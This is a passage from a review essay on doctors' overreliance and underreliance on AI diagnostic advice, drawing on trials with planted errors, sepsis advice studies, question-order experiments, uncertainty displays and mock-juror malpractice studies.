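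However, a trial can't show a doctor that the model has used the wrong weight for a particular child, and removing the calculation from the screen would make that error harder to catch. The comparison with drugs also works less well for a general-purpose language model, which can answer many more kinds of question than researchers could test in separate trials.

People also want explanations for reasons other than accuracy, among which Hildt lists informed consent, accountability and the detection of bias. A patient who knows why a program recommends an operation can object that a reason doesn't apply to them, and a doctor who has to defend a decision can cite the program's reasons as well as its output. Unfaithful reasoning serves these purposes badly because it can mislead patients and doctors about why the program made its recommendation. Hildt also notes that there is little evidence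 on whether explanations deliver these benefits.

Removing explanations could also increase underreliance. The dispatchers in Copenhagen seem to have neglected good alerts from a program that gave no reasons, and Hildt thinks the lack of an explanation may have contributed. She cites Julia Amann and colleagues, who suggest that adding one could increase trust and compliance. Nobody tested this, but if explanations make people follow advice more, they help when the advice is usually better than people's own judgement.

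Removing explanations would not prevent most of the harm from wrong advice. In Xu's experiment with the public, the loss from wrong advice was about 70% as large when people saw only the answer and a confidence level as when they also saw a written explanation.

A narrower restriction would keep the parts of an explanation that a doctor can check and remove phrases that imitate thinking, such as "let me reconsider". Software could still show the patient's weight and the formula used to calculate a dose, the marked spot on an X-ray, or the relevant passage of a guideline. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* similarly argues that AI helps when it makes information easier to verify and does harm when a fluent explanation ends the discussion too early.

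To test this, researchers could give doctors the same right and wrong answers in three forms: alone, with checkable evidence, and with the same evidence written as a train of thought. If doctors accepted more wrong answers with the train of thought than with the plain evidence, the difference would be due to the humanlike presentation, as Lack and colleagues suspect.

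## Doctors advised by language models

Doctors who have learned how language models go wrong can still be misled by a fluent wrong answer. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, offered ChatGPT's diagnoses to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Physicians who received advice with planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received advice without them.

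### Planted errors and trained doctors

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual reference sources and, if they wished, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were to be subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

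For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Their choice of diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the best answer, 9 if it was reasonable and 0 if it was wrong. Every other item earned at most 1 point, so the total depended heavily on naming the right disease.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
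|---|---|---|---|
| Whole diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Most likely diagnosis only | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The others can't have been misled by it, so the loss among those who consulted it may have been nearer 40 points. Both figures are rough, because a physician who noticed one error may also have begun to doubt the good advice.

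The two groups diagnosed the same cases, so harder cases can't explain the difference between them, though they might in Dratsch's mammogram study. But no physicians worked without AI, so the difference includes both the harm from wrong recommendations and the benefit the other group got from right ones. In Hedman's eardrum experiment, right advice helped about as much as wrong advice hurt. If that were true here, following the errors would account for only about half of the difference.

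That share could also be larger. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy compared with no explanation.

The trial can't show how much the training protected the physicians, because everyone had it. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, writes that it "made no difference", but untrained physicians might have done even worse. The result does show that 20 hours of training doesn't make doctors immune to wrong advice. Training could even make them more likely to accept a wrong answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites research suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they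 have also had AI training, which may be because they follow the advice more readily.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested warnings on 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colour-coded accuracy rating (in traffic-light colours) that averaged scores from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

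The traffic light is an authority cue, but unlike the arbitrary percentages in Warren's chatbot experiment, it was based on a check of the answer. The physicians may have looked harder at the cases with a bad rating, as the researchers intended, or they may have deferred to three models instead of one. Giving some correct recommendations a red light would help distinguish between these explanations.

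None of these trials shows that language models mislead doctors more than older software does. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident wording makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

Some evidence also suggests that doctors don't copy language models wholesale at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, in which a classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. However, a classifier would easily miss a few patients for whom the chatbot changed the doctor's mind, and the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what doctors would have written anyway.

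### Changing a plan without adopting the AI's

Advice can influence doctors even when they don't adopt it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 228 American critical care physicians often moved towards an AI's plan without adopting it. The AI was not a language model, but measuring deference only by whether doctors adopt advice would miss this kind of influence from any adviser.

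In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. To keep up a patient's blood pressure, doctors can give fluid through a drip, drugs called vasopressors, or both. If the patient has too much fluid, doctors can give a diuretic to remove it. The AI could recommend any of twelve combinations of four fluid options and three vasopressor options. It found the 100 most similar patients in past intensive care records and chose the combination with the lowest death rate among them.

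Physicians had 14 to 16 options per case, made up of these twelve treatments and a few conditional ones, such as giving a little fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient doesn't respond. Beforehand, five sepsis experts who had not seen the AI's output rated every option from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). Sivaraman and colleagues called an option optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. Each case had one to four optimal options.

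The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Everyone completed at least four of six complex cases, and one case, chosen at random, came without advice. The last column of the table shows the simulated result if physicians had always followed the advice.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if always followed |
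|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A single recommendation is either optimal or not, so the 31.8% suggests that the AI was right in about two of the six cases. Physicians who saw its recommendation did much better than that. They also did better than physicians without advice, but not significantly (*p* = 0.077). The study's main positive finding is that physicians made better decisions when shown a recommended treatment than when shown a list of options to avoid (*p* = 0.002). The preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, gave *p* = 0.049, so the evidence for this finding is weaker than the 0.002 suggests.

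Without advice, physicians chose the treatment the AI would have recommended 8.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% when they saw its recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues also counted "adjacent" plans, which match the recommendation on either fluid or vasopressors and are one step away on the other. Measuring only agreement would count these plans as rejections. The share of adjacent plans rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor, although this increase was not quite significant (*p* = 0.09), and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good.

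In one case, physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan for vasopressors. The AI couldn't have recommended that plan, because none of its twelve treatments was conditional. The weight of advice would have captured this partial movement if the advice had been a number, but when the advice is chosen from a list of treatments, an experimenter who counts only exact matches will record no influence.

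Physicians' agreement with an AI can also overstate its influence. In some cases, the AI warned physicians against a treatment that the experts thought good. Of the physicians who saw the warning, 95.9% chose something else, but so did 84.5% of those who didn't see it, so the AI's effect was about 11 percentage points.

Sivaraman and colleagues call the partial movement "advice adaptation" and credit it with protecting decisions from poor advice. When the advice was poor, plans adjacent to the AI's recommendation were optimal far more often than plans further from it. But this depends on which mistakes the AI made. In these cases, the best treatment was often one step away from the recommended one, so moving most of the way towards the recommendation was a good idea. If the AI had recommended a lot of fluid for a patient who needed a diuretic, moving towards its plan would have done harm.

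The researchers think that physicians adapted the advice because disagreement made them reconsider the patient. Of the 158 who left comments, seven gave a similar account. One spent longer on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". In a companion study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), 25 physicians thought aloud while treating sepsis cases, and AI information led them to resolve contradictions or consider alternative plans. This evidence makes the explanation credible, but it doesn't show that reconsidering the patient improved the decisions.

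The same AI had looked better than doctors when the team tested it on the records of 6,928 past patients, but that advantage disappeared in most kinds of complex case. A physician who knew only the AI's overall results would have had good reason to defer to it, but would have been wrong to do so on the cases in this experiment.

### The case for deferring more

On those six cases, the physicians did better than their adviser, but language models now often outperform doctors. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians read each patient's written record at three stages and listed possible diagnoses. The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or a very close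 one.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, so respect for AI can't explain the model's lead. They almost always said that they couldn't tell. (One of them ventured a guess about 16% of the time and was nearly always right, but that is too seldom to matter much.)

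In another of the study's experiments, an early version of o1 had a median score of 89% on five cases about how to manage a patient. Physicians using conventional resources had scored 34%. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and stronger models have since replaced it.

The early version of o1 was not significantly better than physicians at listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones a doctor has to consider straight away. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases and found that listing possible diagnoses was consistently their weakest skill, behind final diagnosis and management.

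In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two colleagues draw on this kind of evidence to argue that AI working alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the AI to perform worse if a doctor can override it.

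Some arithmetic shows why this could be true even of a good doctor. Suppose the doctor corrects a share *c* of the AI's mistakes and replaces a share *r* of its right answers with wrong ones. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, supervision changes accuracy by *c*(1 − *a*) − *ra*. As the AI improves, the doctor has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to replace. The table assumes the doctor corrects 30% of the mistakes.

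| AI accuracy | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 patients | Share of right answers the doctor can spoil before supervision does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 30 | 3.3% |
| 98% | 6 | 0.6% |

In Gaube's 2021 X-ray experiment, radiologists rejected half of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice. At those rates, their diagnoses would be more accurate than the advice if it was right less than 83% of the time, and less accurate if it was right more often. The internal and emergency physicians rejected 38% of the wrong advice and 25% of the right advice, so their threshold would be 60%. These rates would probably change with a better adviser, since doctors who knew that an AI was 98% accurate might defer to it more, as Emanuel and colleagues would want.

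Experiments on real teams have had similar results. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Emanuel and colleagues rely on. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but the combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The sepsis experiment fits this pattern, because its physicians were better than the AI.

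If the argument is right, underreliance harms patients every time a doctor overrules a model's correct diagnosis, and policies that require a doctor's approval make that harm routine. The essay also cites a 2023 trial of real patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

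### Do doctors defer too little to language models?

Emanuel and colleagues blame teams' poor performance partly on algorithm aversion, which they say appears in about 75% of studies and is strongest among experts. The experiments on doctors give this explanation less support. Gaube's radiologists followed advice about as often whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a colleague, and the national security professionals in Logg's study also gave little weight to advice from people. Doctors may override a good AI because they are too confident in themselves, in which case they would override a good colleague too.

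The essay's main clinical example also needs careful interpretation. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of their 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those physicians had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who had deferred to GPT-4's own answers would have done much better. But they had to prompt the model themselves, and some may never have received the answers it gave when the researchers entered the cases. Their lower scores therefore don't necessarily show that they rejected correct recommendations.

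Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield sees the opposite problem in the five management cases from the *Science* paper. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 41% on these cases, GPT-4 alone 42%, and physicians without it 34%. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Xing suggests that the physicians may have unconsciously deferred to the model. That is possible, but physicians and the model could have reached similar averages while losing points on different questions. Neither pair of averages shows how physicians responded to particular advice.

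Most comparisons that favour AI take away information a doctor would normally have. Brodeur's physicians read the same kind of text as the model and couldn't examine the patient, notice distress or look at a scan. In practice, a doctor may overrule an AI because of something nobody typed into the record. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Emanuel and colleagues still favour collaboration in radiology, where the information is mostly an image, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

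Better diagnoses on paper may not lead to better health either. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* replies to the essay by citing a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, where a language model's support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. This is a good reason to measure outcomes, but the model was advising clinicians, so the trial provides little evidence about AI working alone. Emanuel and colleagues could even cite it as another example of disappointing results when clinicians work with AI.

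*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026) quotes John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, as saying that "physicians have to be in the loop." He also asked whether anyone would want a language model to treat their chest pain. Patients' preferences don't show whether doctors or language models make fewer mistakes. The essay has authors with interests of their own, too. One runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI.

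### How many errors doctors catch

The value of supervision depends on how well doctors spot a model's mistakes, and the little direct evidence is discouraging. Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations, or false statements, in medical information from GPT-4o. The clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

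This result supports both worries. Clinicians who miss five out of six false statements offer little protection against overreliance and add little to a model that is usually right. A doctor who caught wrong diagnoses at the same rate would correct about 16 of the 100 mistakes that a 90% accurate AI makes per 1,000 patients, and wrongly changing 1.8% of the AI's right answers would cancel that benefit. However, the clinicians were inexperienced and the encounters were simulated. Spotting a false sentence is also a different task from judging a diagnosis, and Gaube's radiologists did much better at judging diagnoses.

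Catching more errors takes time. Ashoo divides checking an AI's answer into three steps: whether its sources exist and contain what it claims, whether it has interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. A doctor can do the first by opening a link. The second requires reading the studies closely enough to notice, for instance, that they excluded patients like the doctor's own. A doctor who completes all three steps has done much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

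## Whether the doctor or the AI answers first

Because thorough checking takes so long, researchers have looked for quicker ways to keep doctors thinking. One is to have doctors settle on a diagnosis before they see the AI's. They then have their own view to compare with the advice, and they have already done the thinking that an authoritative answer might otherwise replace.

This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Medicine already uses others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In their fact-checking study, Warren and colleagues distinguish remedies that make people consider the evidence themselves from those that inform them about the AI's reliability. Cognitive forcing is the first kind and changes only the order in which doctors think or how much effort they make, while showing the AI's uncertainty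 is the second kind because it changes how much authority they think the AI has.

Both kinds of remedy could simply make people less willing to follow any advice. Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Judging a remedy therefore requires measuring how often people accept incorrect advice and how often they accept correct advice.

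A remedy that lowers acceptance of both right and wrong advice can do harm. In the earlier example of an 80% accurate doctor with a 90% accurate AI, for every 1,000 patients, the AI is right in 180 of their disagreements and wrong in 80. A remedy is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers acceptance of wrong advice by more than 2.25 percentage points for every point by which it lowers acceptance of right advice. With the 70% accurate AI, 0.6 points would be enough.

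### Three ways to make people think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 Americans recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

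In the ordinary designs, the AI's advice appeared immediately, and one version also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was low. Of the three forcing designs, one made people choose before seeing the advice and then reconsider, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one made them click a button to see it. Each participant used two designs, and some answered without AI.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
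|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Buçinca and colleagues don't report the third row, but it follows approximately from the others. The forcing designs lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points and acceptance of right advice by about 5, so people became better at telling the two apart. Their total score hardly changed, because right advice was three times as common. If the effects stayed the same, forcing would lower accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 80% of the time. (The 5-point loss is small enough to be chance, in which case forcing would look better.)

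The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. The percentage confidence also made no significant difference.

In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people on average liked and trusted the forcing designs only slightly less than the ordinary ones, and neither difference was significant. People did find the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless write that the designs that reduced overreliance most got the worst ratings. They base this mainly on a correlation in which people who liked and trusted a system less did better when it was wrong. Sceptical people would produce that correlation by ignoring advice under any design.

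Participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking showed the clearest dislike of forcing, rating their wish to use the system at 3.44 out of 5 with it and 3.75 without it. But they also benefited most from it on the full task of choosing both the ingredient to remove and its replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their success rate from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to 6% for everyone else.

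### A first or a second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested how the order of advice affected 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, which were based on real patients and had been used in Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

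The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In the first-opinion group, 27 physicians pasted in the case, read the AI's five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, and then wrote their own answers. In the second-opinion group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google or a medical database, then pasted in the case and their answers. The AI gave its own analysis and a table comparing it with theirs, with comments on each diagnosis, and the physicians kept or revised their answers. The first-opinion group could also ask for such a table.

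| | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's second opinion | 146 | 75% |
| Physicians after seeing the AI's second opinion | 146 | 82% |
| Physicians with the AI's first opinion | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Answering before the AI did not help doctors in this trial and may have made them less accurate.

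That isn't surprising, given that the AI scored 12 points higher than the doctors did alone. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show how often doctors accepted wrong advice in either order. In the second-opinion group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after doctors saw the AI's analysis. The lower scores could reflect bad advice, or doctors who misjudged good advice.

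The trial also had no separate control group. The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, so looking at the case again could explain some of their later improvement. The comparison with the first-opinion group doesn't have this problem, but it involves different doctors.

Physicians with ordinary GPT-4 had scored 76% on the same cases in Goh's trial. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement, since the AI alone did about equally well in both trials. One reason may be that the new system gave every doctor a full analysis, whereas Goh's physicians had to prompt the model themselves. The new participants had also used generative AI more.

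These doctors showed no dislike of answering first, unlike some of Buçinca's participants. In the second-opinion group, 98% enjoyed working with the tool, compared with 96% in the first-opinion group. But the doctors had volunteered for a study of AI, and each tried only one order.

### An AI that repeats the doctor's answer

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent, but the AI's opinion often wasn't. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers were already in the text it received, so they could still influence its analysis.

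The team compared 29 of the AI's analyses from each group with doctors' first answers to the same cases. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received the doctor's answers, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

A doctor who sees the AI list the same diagnoses may take this as confirmation from an expert source, even though the AI has partly repeated what the doctor wrote. That could make a wrong first diagnosis harder to abandon. It might also explain why the second-opinion group did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps, though the team didn't test whether the AI's analyses were less accurate when they overlapped more with the doctor's.

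This problem comes from how the software handled the doctor's answers, and designers could avoid it. The software could send the case to the model without the doctor's answers, store the model's analysis, and show it only after the doctor had committed to a diagnosis. A separate request could then compare the analysis with the diagnosis. Everett's trial tested one way of asking for a second opinion, and a more independent version might do better.

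### How order affects right and wrong advice

*Who Goes First?*, a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, found that those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing first seems to have made them more attached to their own view, which prevents some overreliance on the AI but leads to more underreliance.

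Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned the order in their experiments on skin diagnosis. Half of the participants answered alone and then saw the AI's advice. The others answered with the advice on screen and then reconsidered after it disappeared. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for the public and for primary care physicians.

Seeing the AI's answer first increased the share of "deferential" participants, who got cases right only when the AI did. Among the public, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points and was not significant after adjusting for other differences. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written explanations. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference is three or four people. Xu and colleagues call their results "clear evidence" for having clinicians answer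 first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports more cautiously that answering first "may mitigate overreliance".

Other experiments suggest that answering first offers limited protection. Pesapane's radiologists in Milan deferred to shifted grades almost as often when they had decided first as when they had not. Everyone in Hedman's eardrum experiment also answered first, but they still changed about half of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. However, they saw the photographs again in a new order, so many may not have remembered their first answers.

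Answering first may also change how doctors feel about the AI's advice. *The Devil's Advocate*, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, discusses an experiment with 30 specialists in rehabilitation medicine. It argues that contradictions are more obvious when the advice comes after the doctor's own judgement, and that this can threaten the doctor's professional identity, especially for senior experts. If so, some doctors would reject correct advice to protect their standing, even if they had no particular doubts about the AI's accuracy.

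### Uncertainty displays and warnings

Unlike changing who answers first, a good display of the AI's uncertainty could improve both numbers, because doctors would know to defer when the AI is probably right and to look harder when it may be wrong. This works only if the stated uncertainty tracks the AI's accuracy.

The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two clinical studies of the idea. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI appeared highly certain, perhaps because a high figure acted as an authority cue and discouraged them from checking. In the other, explanations helped experts but not non-experts with the AI's low-certainty recommendations. An expert who learns that the AI is unsure can fall back on their own knowledge, which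 a beginner may not have.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners assessed patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. When wrong AI advice changed the examiners' minds, the AI's own output was often unstable. Showing them that instability might have warned them, but the study did not test this.

General warnings look less promising. In the experiments on health information and sycophantic chatbots described earlier, warnings changed people's opinions of the AI more than they changed its influence. A reminder that AI makes mistakes applies equally to its right and wrong answers, so even a warning that people obeyed would tend to make them follow both less often.

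The traffic-light trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings about particular answers. Its 7.6-point gain is the strongest evidence here that a remedy can improve doctors' diagnoses. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, doctors improved by about 15 points on those cases. But the published result combines all six cases, so some of the gain could have come from green lights that encouraged doctors to accept correct advice. Both kinds of improvement would help patients, but only improvement on the cases with planted errors would show less overreliance.

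Doctors who saw the lights also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, so the trial can't separate their effects. The two might work against each other. The scoping review describes a study in which sharing an AI's performance figures increased clinicians' trust, which could make them accept more of its errors. The lights also depend on ratings from three models, so a wrong answer could get a green light if those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

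### Training and practice with failures

Training doctors about AI before they use it is meant to correct their beliefs about it. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recommends such training. In its experiment, 21 clinicians assessed children's records, sometimes with software that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested whether the child had autism. Clinicians still in training were right 69% of the time when the software was right and never when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right 56% of the time when the software was right and 67% of the time when it was wrong. But the experiment didn't test training about AI, and the overall results imply that the clinicians still in training made only four decisions with wrong advice.

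The physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of such training, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. The scoping review also describes research in which education about AI did not change clinicians' trust in it. In other studies it covers, knowing more about AI either did not affect clinicians' decisions or made them worse.

Practice on cases where a tool fails might teach doctors more than a general course, but the cases would need clear answers. Jones's participants learned to resist a model that was always wrong because they saw the correct answer after each question. The doctors studied by Vinas and colleagues saw only patients' outcomes and kept overrating a useless drug.

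Doctors who practise only on an AI's failures could start rejecting its correct advice too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which trust fell sharply after people saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was still performing within the expected range. A better exercise would mix successes and failures and show where the failures occur. For example, a doctor who practised with Jabbour's biased model could learn to ignore its pneumonia warnings for patients over 80 but still use it for younger ones.

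### Advice only when the doctor asks

Showing the AI's advice only when doctors ask for it gives them time to think first, but doesn't tell them how reliable the AI is. This was one of Buçinca's three forcing designs, and the experiment couldn't show whether it worked by itself. Qazi's physicians could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, but errors planted in its advice still lowered their scores.

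Doctors are most likely to ask the AI when they are unsure. Deferring to a good AI helps most then, but doctors are also least able to recognise its mistakes. The AI's confidence could therefore help determine which advice they see.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, leaving the rest to clinicians, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure. In his team's study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, AI assistance did not improve accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The team found that radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure.

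This could reduce both kinds of error, because it would withhold much of the AI's least reliable advice and prevent doctors from overruling the AI where it is strongest. But it would also remove the doctor from the cases where the AI is confident, so if the AI were wrong about one of them, nobody would have formed a first opinion to compare with its answer.

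## Courts, patients and regulators

All of these remedies depend on doctors being willing to overrule an AI they think is wrong. But a doctor who overrules it and is mistaken may have to defend that decision in court. Two radiologists in Kim's aneurysm study mentioned this pressure. An experimenter who counts only final decisions can't tell whether a doctor followed the AI because of this pressure or because they believed it.

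### Mock jurors and missed findings

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November story for Axios, describes simulated malpractice cases from Michael Bernstein's team at Brown University. More than 1,300 people took part (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

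When an AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of the mock jurors sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Jurors sided with the plaintiff less often when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

The radiologist again overruled a correct AI in a follow-up experiment with 282 mock jurors. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, 74.7% of jurors sided with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* compares this with 56.3% when the radiologist had not used AI, a difference of about 18 percentage points. The 56.3% seems to come from the team's earlier experiment, which used a different sample, because all 282 jurors in the follow-up read about a radiologist who used AI.

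Fewer jurors sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result (52.9%, about the same as without AI). Jurors had to decide whether the radiologist used the "care, skill, and knowledge" that radiologists ordinarily use (AJMC, 2026), and a second look is evidence of care even when it leads to the same wrong answer. This may explain the result better than AuntMinnie's suggestion that jurors had penalised doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding. The radiologists in these cases had rejected that finding.

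Jurors were also less likely to rule against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate, though this effect could depend heavily on which error rate they hear. The aneurysm software in the earlier example classified 95% of people correctly, but 49 of its 68 alarms were false. Jurors who hear only the first figure may think it reckless to overrule the software, but they would understand why radiologists often do so if they heard the second.

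Jurors in these cases saw only disagreements in which the AI was right. Real courts see a similarly skewed set of cases, because a patient whose doctor correctly dismisses a false alarm has nothing to sue over. Some of the penalty may still be fair, since the radiologist had a warning that a colleague without AI would have lacked. Testing a version of the case in which a second radiologist found the bleed instead of the AI would show how much of the penalty depends on the warning coming from a machine.

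### Standard care and the AI's backing

Legal scholars had expected doctors to face liability for following an AI's unusual advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a national sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or five times as much, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

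Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, so physicians' opinions matter more there than those of potential jurors. The table arranges both studies' results by the dose the doctor gave. Higher ratings mean that the decision seemed more reasonable. (The 2026 paper prints one of the physicians' ratings as 60.07, a misprint for 6.07.)

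| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Five times standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
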